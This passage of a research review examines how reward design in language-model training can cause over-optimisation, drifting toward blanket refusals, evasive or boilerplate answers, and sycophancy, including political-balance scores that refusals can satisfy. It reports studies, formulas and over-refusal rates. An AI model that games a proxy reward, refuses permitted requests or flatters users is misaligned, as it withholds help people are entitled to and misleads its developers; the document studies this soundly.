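The second change produced some of the best early evidence of over-optimisation. When raters followed the new instructions, the harmlessness rating of an assistant trained on the old human comparisons fell in the later stages of training. A separate score of how harmful its responses were kept improving, so it had probably not become more dangerous. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more and more evasive, which the old reward model rewarded and the new raters marked down.

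The assistant trained on AI feedback was almost never evasive, but too much training could make it overly harsh and led it to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles and averaging over 16 of them seemed to help, as did limiting the AI judge's confidence. When the judge reasoned step by step, it assigned its choice a probability close to 100%, so the researchers capped that probability at 60%. A probability of 60% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.4 points and one of 99% to 4.6 points, so the cap greatly reduces what the model can gain from an extreme response.

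### Optimising past the peak

Human ratings are expensive, so it is hard to track true approval through a whole training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised a language model against them. The smaller model's score is a proxy for the large model's score, which is the "gold" reward.

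The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on factors such as the reward model's size and its training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The reward is back to its starting value at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is about 2.7 times as large and the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. Beyond that point, by this formula, the training has done more harm than good.

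Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores. A KL penalty didn't improve them, but made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

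$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among responses, and $\rho$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the predicted pattern. When data is the limit, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 12%.

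Aouad and colleagues suggest setting the KL budget at about $\log(\rho M)$. That may be good general advice, but like the KL penalty, it wouldn't stop a model from refusing everything. With 100,000 comparisons the budget could be as high as 11.5, and moving from 1% refusals to 100% uses only 4.6 if the mix of refusals stays the same. Neither study looked at refusals, so they show how over-optimisation works in general, but not how often it leads a model to refuse every question.

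### How refusals spread to harmless prompts

Two recent studies measured the spread directly. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the models learned by imitating example responses and received no reward. Lu and colleagues then tracked how much probability the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave to a fixed set of refusals.

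For the prompt "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", that probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. This is only one prompt, and the model's ordinary answers remained good. Still, if a model did refuse 10% of the time, a badly designed reward in a later stage of training would have many refusals to reinforce.

After training, the models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, such as a question about eliminating jobs at a company. Lu and colleagues also estimated the gradient similarity in the update formula above and found that it stayed high between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts throughout training. To reduce over-refusal, they added a preliminary stage that trains the model's middle layers to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, so that learning to refuse harmful prompts has less effect on harmless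 ones. This reduced over-refusal while keeping most of the safety benefit.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a harmful prompt lead a model to refuse harmless ones. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains harmless phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". A model that learns to refuse the whole request may come to associate those phrases with refusal. Xue and colleagues call such phrases refusal triggers.

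To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. A model fine-tuned only on harmful prompts and refusals refused 100% of the resulting harmless prompts. They then used 248 such prompts, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data, and compared them with about 22,000 general-purpose examples. The table gives the percentage of prompts that an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL):

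| Prompts | Before | SFT, general examples | SFT, matched examples | RL, general examples | RL, matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary chat (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Harmless but sensitive (JailbreakBench) | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
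| Harmless but harmful-sounding (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmful (SORRY-Bench) | 14.3% | 98.6% | 92.1% | 91.8% | 74.7% |

The second column of results shows near-universal refusal, but this came from imitation rather than an agreement signal. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward rule that checked whether a response was harmful. The model learned to refuse almost every harmful-sounding prompt but still answered all the maths problems, so the reward spread refusals mainly to prompts that resembled the harmful ones.

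The matched examples sharply reduced over-refusal, but the model also refused fewer harmful prompts. In the reinforcement learning runs, the share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss other ways of not answering.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that came closer to producing general refusal. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason about a request before replying. On harmful prompts, a moderation program rated the answer for several kinds of harm, and any answer whose highest rating was below 0.1 earned the full reward of 1. A refusal could earn the full reward, but so could a blank reply or an irrelevant remark about cocktails in response to a question about Molotov cocktails.

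Early runs used only harmful prompts for training. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model also began refusing harmless and ambiguous prompts. Once all eight responses in a group earn a reward of 1, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. The evidence is the sharp drop in response length and a set of example replies, so it isn't clear how close the model came to refusing everything.

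### Mixing in harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues fixed this by adding harmless prompts, which a separate reward model scored for helpfulness. A refusal could get the top score on a harmful prompt but would usually score badly on a harmless one. They also included prompts from OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model can handle prompts that are easy to tell apart by learning to refuse whatever sounds dangerous.

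Raising the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% made the model safer but also made it refuse more and reason less, as the calculation at the start of this section would suggest. The OR-Bench prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe. Refusals also fell on XSTest, a different set of harmless requests that sound harmful. Scoring the harmful prompts for helpfulness instead gave a similar trade-off but less control over the balance.

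Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, kept the mixture "to prevent collapse into strict refusals". On harmful prompts, they also rewarded the model for exploring harmful interpretations in its private reasoning, and separately for giving a safe answer. The idea is that thinking a request through helps the model tell whether it is dangerous. A first version gave one combined reward to the whole response, but the harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately solved this.

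The resulting model scored 0.930 on a combination of safety and willingness to answer harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 for one rewarded only for its answers. But the combination is a quadratic mean,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{safety}^2 + \text{compliance}^2}{2}}$$

which favours lopsided models. One that refused everything, with perfect safety and zero compliance, would score 0.71, slightly more than a model that got 70% on both. The scores in this comparison are well above that level, but the two rates are worth checking separately.

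### Adding, constraining or multiplying

A designer who scores each response from 0 to 1 for both safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$ has to combine the two scores. The way the designer combines them matters most for refusals. In the table below, a refusal that offers safe alternatives gets an illustrative helpfulness score of 0.5.

| Request and response | $s$ | $h$ | $s+h$ | $s \times h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
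| Harmless request, full answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless request, bare refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful request, full answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful request, bare refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful request, refusal with alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A model that gives everyone a bare refusal gets half the maximum score if safety and helpfulness are added, and zero if they are multiplied. With addition, answering a harmless request still scores higher than refusing when the grader is accurate. But if the grader wrongly marks a harmless answer as unsafe with probability $e$, an answer with helpfulness $h$ scores $1 - e + h$ on average, against 1 for refusing, so refusing is better whenever $e > h$. For a mediocre answer with $h = 0.3$, any error rate above 30% is enough. With multiplication, the answer scores $(1-e)h$ on average, which beats a bare refusal at any error rate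 below 100%.

Neither rule handles a justified bare refusal well, because both score it the same as the dangerous answer. Under addition, the designer can break the tie by giving safety more weight, but that also strengthens the incentive to refuse harmless requests. Under multiplication, the bare refusal earns 0 whatever the weights, so a good refusal needs to be somewhat helpful.

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, replaces the sum with a constraint. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it as casting safety as a cost. The general approach is to maximise helpfulness while keeping average harm $c$ below a limit $C$, using

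$$\mathbb{E}[h] - \mu\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - C)$$

The weight $\mu$ rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. Extra caution therefore stops increasing the reward once the model is safe enough, whereas with a fixed sum it continues to. For a harmful request, a bare refusal scores higher than a full answer with $h = c = 1$ once $\mu$ is above 1. But if $C$ is set below the lowest harm score that a real answer can get, only a model that refuses can satisfy the constraint, and $\mu$ keeps rising until the model does so.

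OpenAI chose multiplication. Its safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe and which the company used for GPT-5, rewards a response to a safety-related prompt with

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score is 1 for full compliance with the content policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a minor one. A response can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by clearly explaining a justified refusal and offering safe alternatives.

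"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" compares safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise identical versions of a model similar to o4-mini. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, safe-completion training made responses to ambiguous, dual-use requests safer and left safety on other requests about the same. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use requests and by more than one point, on a four-point scale, on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious requests comes from the scale itself, which gives a hard refusal the lowest mark.

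The human reviews are better evidence, since the reviewers judged the responses without seeing the policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. GPT-5 beat the older o3 by a similar margin, but those two models differ in many other ways.

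The formula could reward the wrong behaviour in two ways. First, a minor violation with $s = 0.7$ and $h = 1$ earns 0.7, more than a fully safe refusal with $h = 0.5$. This may be why there were slightly more violations on malicious requests about illicit behaviour in the controlled experiment. Yuan and colleagues think these violations were mostly less severe. Second, if the grader gives credit for indirect help to refusals of harmless requests, a model could learn to answer every request with the same courteous refusal and list of alternatives, much like the boilerplate in *Constitutional AI*. There is no sign that this happened in these tests, since helpfulness on harmless requests went up.

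### One point for being neither harmful nor over-cautious

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta use a single condition instead of combining two scores. A response earns 1 point if a language-model judge finds it neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. A refusal counts as an over-refusal only if the request was not unsafe, so a bare refusal of a harmful request earns the full point. A well-explained refusal earns the same point, so this reward gives the model no incentive to explain itself.

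A model that refuses everything would earn a point for each harmful prompt in the training set and nothing for the rest. Its average score would be 0.5 if half the prompts were harmful and 0.9 if 90% were. The score of a bare refuser under multiplication wouldn't depend on the mix in this way.

The WaltzRL method trains two models together. One drafts a reply to the user. The other checks the draft and sends advice for a revision if it finds the draft unsafe or over-cautious. The adviser earns a reward when the revision scores higher than the draft, provided that it also classified the draft correctly. Both models started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

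| System | Successful attacks, average of three tests | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench hard set | Harmless prompts refused, FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 48.7% | 11.0% |
| One model trained with the reward | 12.2% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| The same with a safety filter | 5.3% | 20.7% | 9.2% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

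Most of the fall in over-refusal comes from the reward. Training a single model with it lowers the over-refusal rate on OR-Bench from 45.3% to 11.9%, and adding a second model as an adviser lowers it by only two more percentage points. The adviser contributes more to safety, cutting the share of attacks that succeed from 12.2% to 3.7%.

The OR-Bench result probably makes the method look better than it is, because the harmless-looking training prompts came from the same collection. Refusals hardly changed on FORTRESS, which wasn't used in training, but it matters that they didn't increase while the model became much safer. Performance on general tests also held up, although the training included no ordinary helpfulness prompts.

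Zhang and colleagues also replaced the adviser with a program that had the correct verdict on each draft and sent a standard instruction. The share of attacks that succeeded fell to 7.0%, but the model still refused 28.2% of the OR-Bench prompts. They suggest that a model won't answer something that looks risky unless it is given a reason, which an instruction alone doesn't provide.

### When raters punish refusals

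Training on approval can also make a model less likely to refuse. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained one assistant on helpfulness comparisons alone, and its responses to harmful prompts became more harmful during training. They think it was becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as how to make anthrax. Another assistant, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, became less harmful over the same stretch of training. Both were trained with the same method, so the direction of the change depended on what the raters had been asked to prefer.

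Users are especially likely to rate valid refusals poorly, because they didn't get what they wanted. Suppose a harmful answer gets +1 from the user and −1 from a safety rater, and a refusal gets the reverse. If the user's rating has weight $w$ and the safety rater's has weight $1-w$, the refusal scores $1-2w$ and the harmful answer scores $2w-1$, so the refusal scores higher only when $w$ is below one half.

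The same pressure applies to disagreement. A model risks a bad rating if it corrects a user's mistake, and may get a good one if it goes along with it. Telling users what they want to hear is known as sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

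Over-refusal and sycophancy are both ways of avoiding disapproval, but from different people. A developer who corrects one by changing the weights may get more of the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses. A model can also have both problems, refusing sensitive questions and flattering users on everything else, so a developer has to test for each separately.

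### Over-refusal in deployed models

Published refusal rates depend heavily on the test. The hard set of OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts that strong models tend to refuse, so a rate of 45% there doesn't mean a model refuses nearly half of its users' requests. Anthropic's test of harmless requests on sensitive topics gives far lower figures. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, refused 0.23% of them, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1. The refused requests were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

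Over-refusal seems to be generally low in the models of 2026. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 has "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model", while responding safely to harmful single-turn requests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. Both developers tested their own models, but the results suggest that safety training needn't lead to more and more refusals.

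Progress is less even in cybersecurity, where legitimate and malicious requests can look almost identical. When Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in the coding tool Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Some refusals come from separate classifiers that run alongside the model, so changing the model's reward can't prevent them. Anthropic uses such classifiers, and it chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because that model is more capable at cyber tasks. Anthropic says these classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The safety filter in the WaltzRL experiments also produced false alarms.

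## Political balance scores that evasive answers can satisfy

The thumbs-up ratings behind sycophancy come from one user at a time. Developers who want a model to be politically fair instead compare opposing groups, checking whether the model treats both sides of a dispute equally or whether both sides approve of its answers equally. A model can treat both sides equally by refusing to answer either.

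Suppose a developer asks a model for the case for gun control and the case for gun rights, and gets the responses $y_L$ and $y_R$. The developer scores each response on some quality $f$, such as depth or warmth, and penalises the difference:

$$|f(y_L) - f(y_R)|$$

If the two responses are the same stock refusal, the penalty is zero, the lowest possible, whatever $f$ measures. Real answers about two different subjects will nearly always differ a little.

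Refusing only one side is very unequal, though, so this penalty doesn't always push a model towards refusal. Suppose a judge finds unequal treatment in a share $d$ of the pairs in which the model answers both sides, in every pair in which it refuses only one, and in no pair in which it refuses both. If the model refuses each prompt independently with probability $p$, the share of unequal pairs is

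$$d(1-p)^2 + 2p(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = (1-d)/(2-d)$. Below that point, reducing inequality means refusing less, and above it, refusing more. If $d$ is 0.8, a model that already refuses more than 17% of political prompts gets pushed towards refusing them all. If its refusals always cover both sides of a topic, there is no safe starting point, because every extra refusal lowers the penalty. Chance correction removes a similar incentive when the reward depends on two models giving matching answers.

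*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists refusal among eight ways to approximate neutrality. It rates refusal as fair, safe and clear, but not as useful to the user or respectful of the user's freedom to get information. A reward for balance alone credits a refusal for its strengths without penalizing it for these two failings.

### Maximum equal approval

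In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that a model asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would call a fair representation of their view, with the same percentage approving on each side. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and describes it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. Equal approval isn't enough by itself, because it's easy to write an answer that neither side likes.

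The approval rates below are made up, but they show what each half of the definition does:

| Response | Left approves | Right approves | Gap | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5% | 5% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Account of both sides' arguments | 45% | 45% | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| One-sided answer | 80% | 30% | 50 | 55% | 30% |

A reward based only on the gap gives the refusal and the account of both sides the same score. The one-sided answer scores highest on average approval, and the account of both sides scores highest on maximum equal approval.

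The wording of the survey question also affects how well a refusal scores. Stray would ask people whether the answer fairly represents their view alongside other views, rather than whether it's the answer they wanted. A refusal represents nobody's view, so people have a reason to say no. If Stray asked instead whether the answer was biased against them, a refusal would probably score very well.

Measuring the gap from a sample of people gives refusals another advantage. Suppose 100 people on each side rate a response, and the true approval rates are equal. If both rates are 45%, the measured rates will still differ by about 5.6 percentage points on average, by chance. If both are 5%, as they might be for a refusal, the measured rates will differ by only about 2.5 points. A penalty on the measured gap therefore slightly favours a refusal over an answer that both sides approve of equally.

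Requiring exactly equal approval could also favor refusals. If a model's only options are a refusal with 5% approval on each side and a good answer with 50% on one side and 40% on the other, only the refusal meets the requirement. Stray's other description of the rule, "the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously", suggests the safer approach of scoring each response by the lower of its two approval rates. The good answer would then score 40 and the refusal 5.

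On the most bitter disputes, the margin may be small. Stray thinks that even the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side, because partisans tend to see careful, balanced coverage as hostile. Since surveying people about every answer is impractical, he suggests training a model to predict each side's approval. For questions like the Gaza one, the predictions would have to be accurate enough to distinguish 20% approval from 5%. A developer also has to decide which groups count as sides, and Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups.

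An earlier design asked people to rate quality as well as agreement. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues collected people's written opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter language model then wrote statements meant to win the whole group's approval, and participants rated them on both measures. "People disagree about taxes" might get a high agreement rating, but participants could still rate its quality as low. A reward model trained to predict individual preferences then ranked the candidate statements by their appeal to the group.

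One of their results suggests that the statements had real content. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement. A statement too vague to offend anyone should have been about as acceptable to them as to everyone else.

### How Political Consistency Training scores a response

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call that work the closest earlier method to theirs. They study covert bias, which is unequal treatment that is hard to notice in any single response. For example, when they asked GPT-5.5 for parallel attacks on two religions, it wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered narrower criticisms instead.

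Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each pair, they ask the model to describe both subjects as good, bad, right and wrong, using five wordings, which gives 1,000 pairs of prompts. Two AI judges produce two scores:

- Sentiment consistency: a judge reads both responses together and looks for differences in framing, with a list of 38 manipulation techniques as a guide.
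- Helpfulness consistency: a judge reads each response separately and decides how fully it did what the user asked.

A model that hedges everything can do well on sentiment consistency but not on helpfulness consistency, while the reverse is true of a model that enthusiastically argues whatever the user requests. Of 23 models from four developers, Claude 3 Opus (2024) came closest to the cautious extreme, with the highest sentiment consistency (48.6%) and the lowest helpfulness consistency (24.4%).

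Phan and colleagues also average the two scores, which overrates refusals. Two identical refusals show no difference in framing, so a model that refused everything would presumably get 100% for sentiment and 0% for helpfulness. Its average would be 50%, whereas multiplying the two scores would give it zero. Eleven of the 23 models averaged less than 50%, including Grok 4.3 at 48.4%.

The training method, Political Consistency Training, does multiply. It takes controversial topics from a Wikipedia list and uses two kinds of prompt, with 500 prompts of each kind.

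The helpfulness prompts ask how good or bad something is, for positions on both the left and the right. A judge scores each response from 0 to 5, and a fixed table converts the score into a reward. A refusal earns −2, and so does an answer that presents both sides without substance. A response that addresses the request without specific evidence earns −0.5. One that supports its case with evidence earns +1, or +2 if it also deals with strong counterarguments in a measured tone.

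The sentiment prompts are neutral, in the form "Tell me about" some topic. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two reference responses in advance, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The judge places the model's response on a scale from 1 (as slanted as the left-wing reference) to 5 (as slanted as the right-wing one). It also gives a second score for substance, and the reward is

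$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{substance}}$$

The balance factor is 4 at the midpoint, 2 for a moderate slant in either direction and 1 for a strong slant. The substance factor is 3 for an answer that gives evidence and reaches a real conclusion, 1 for fence-sitting, and 0 for a broken or generic answer. The table compares this product with two simpler rules that use the same numbers:

| Response | Balance only | Balance + substance | Balance × substance |
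|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with evidence and a conclusion | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Moderately slanted, with evidence and a conclusion | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with evidence and a conclusion | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Flat refusal, if the judge calls it balanced | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The judge's instructions for these prompts give zero for substance to answers "too short or generic to be informative", which should cover most refusals, although the instructions don't mention them. A refusal ties for first place if only balance is scored, ties with a strongly slanted answer if balance and substance are added, and comes last if they are multiplied. Multiplying safety by helpfulness also puts refusals last. A model that refused everything would do badly under the full reward, because refusals also lose points on the helpfulness prompts.

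Evasive answers still score 4 points, more than the 3 for a substantive answer with a strong slant. In a group with only these two kinds of answer, GRPO therefore makes the slanted ones less likely. Suppose a model's substantive answers are either strongly slanted, with probability $s$, or balanced. They earn $12 - 9s$ on average, which is more than 4 unless $s$ is above 89%. So a model would learn to prefer evasion on these prompts only if its substantive answers were rarely balanced.

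### Is each reward unsafe by itself?

Phan and colleagues write that neither reward would work alone. They say the sentiment reward would push the model towards hedging, refusals and presenting both sides, while the helpfulness reward would train it to argue for whatever the prompt requested. They don't demonstrate this, since they report no model trained on only one of the rewards.

The argument about the helpfulness reward is convincing, because nothing in that reward compares the two sides. The argument about the sentiment reward depends on which version of the reward it refers to. The published version includes the substance factor, and the best policy under it is to give balanced, substantive answers. If a model trained on that version became evasive, training would have failed to find the best policy. Without the substance factor, the reward itself would be the cause, because refusing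 every question would earn the maximum.

They came closest to measuring this by changing the model's instructions rather than its training. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the public instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic gives the model on its website. The instructions raised sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average barely changed. This is the trade-off that the argument predicts. But the instructions tell the model to end one-sided arguments with opposing views, and the helpfulness judge marks a response down for discussing opposing views at length. Part of the fall in helpfulness consistency therefore reflects what the judge counts as helpful.

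### Results that depend on AI judges

Phan and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3-14B with GRPO, and the full reward worked well. The last column in the table comes from a separate Anthropic test, in which models receive opposing political requests.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Refusals on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 4% |
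| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 10% |

Training made the model more balanced without making it more evasive. The model also volunteered opposing perspectives about as often as before, 43% of the time compared with 39% before training. This is good evidence that a developer can reward balance without causing refusals if the reward also requires substance. It doesn't show how much of the result came from the multiplication and how much from the separate helpfulness prompts.

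AI models did all the judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored responses during training and wrote the slanted references, and GPT-5.5 scored the final tests. Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other judges, and the trained model came first under all four. But its sentiment score ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the judge, and the other models' rankings changed. GPT-5.5 ranked second of eight models when it was the judge, but fifth when Gemini was.

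The slanted references also define what counts as balanced. If the left-wing reference is subtle and the right-wing one is blatant, the midpoint between them leans right, and the model learns to lean the same way. Phan and colleagues checked four models as possible writers of the references and found that more than half of GPT-5.5's pairs were too similar to be useful, compared with about 2% of Gemini's. They haven't tried references written by people. They also didn't use human labels of political leaning, so the scores can't be used to tell whether people on the left and right would approve of the answers equally, which is what Stray would measure.

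### Refusals in companies' bias tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both count refusals in their political tests, but in different ways. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with separate scores for even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals. In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which gives the technical details, a pair counts as even-handed if an AI grader rates the two responses as "similarly helpful". Two equally unhelpful refusals could qualify, so a model that refused all 2,700 prompts might score 100% for even-handedness. Its refusal rate would also be 100%, so the two scores should be read together.

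The grader can also score evasion as fairness. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, it sometimes approved pairs in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for instance by only noting that the issue is complex. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude graded those pairs as uneven. If both responses had been evasive in the same way, only the refusal score could have caught the evasion, because the comparison would have shown no difference.

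In the 2025 results, the model that refused most was also the least even-handed. Llama 4 refused 9% of the time and scored 66% for even-handedness, while Grok 4 scored 96% and almost never refused. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without special instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so refusals can't explain the improvement. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores for Opus 4.7 (95%) and Sonnet 4.6 (96%) but no refusal rates. Those scores alone can't rule out evasion, although the 3% refusal rate that Phan and colleagues report for Opus 4.7 makes it unlikely for that model.

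OpenAI scores each response separately, so two matching refusals don't cancel out. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic with five questions that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. An AI grader looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
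- covering only one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason under OpenAI's published rules for its models

A model that refused every question would avoid the first four kinds of bias but commit the fifth whenever it had no valid reason to refuse. Its overall score would depend on how heavily the grader weighted refusals. OpenAI found that its models rarely refused without a valid reason, and more often showed bias by expressing personal opinions, covering an issue one-sidedly or amplifying the user's view.

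Political neutrality is a training target as well as something these evaluations measure. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for responses that fit a list of character traits. One is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A model that refused every political question would meet that description, but it wouldn't meet others on the list, such as being willing to discuss political issues and trying to explain different perspectives. The low refusal rates suggest that the combination works.

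### Declining a verdict and declining to inform

Penalising every refusal would be a mistake if refusing is sometimes the right response. Whether abortion is wrong depends partly on values, and reasonable people disagree about it. Fisher and colleagues point out that neutrality respects people's freedom to decide such questions. A model that gave millions of users its own verdict could influence politics far more than any individual. If neutral answers are penalised as evasive, the model may learn to give its opinion whenever someone asks.

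But a model can decline to give a verdict and still inform the user by explaining the law, the evidence and each side's reasons. One of Anthropic's traits for Claude says it should provide information or discuss perspectives on topics such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. When a model withholds information as well, the effects may be unequal even if the refusals are equal. Fisher and colleagues give the example of members of a minority group who can't find out what their rights are. They also argue that taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

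The reward designs in this section differ on whether a balanced answer needs a conclusion. Stray asked a small Llama model about Gaza several times and suggested, without surveying anyone to check, that the best default was probably the answer that set out arguments on both sides and left the question open. Phan and colleagues' sentiment judge would probably mark that answer down, because full credit for substance requires "a genuine evaluative conclusion". The conclusion can be qualified, but a balanced answer without one earns at most 4 points out of 12, and may earn 0 if the judge classifies it as merely listing perspectives. This reward therefore discourages informative answers that leave the verdict to the reader, as well as empty ones.

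A designer could keep the multiplication but change what counts as substance. On questions of value, a response would get full credit for accurate facts and a fair account of the main arguments, with or without a verdict. On questions that the evidence settles, it would also have to state the answer, because leaving it out would withhold information. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting both sides equally can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. A model would do this if it called the shape of the earth a matter of debate. A flat refusal would still earn nothing on either kind of question. Deciding which kind a question is would be harder, since the two sides often disagree about that as well.
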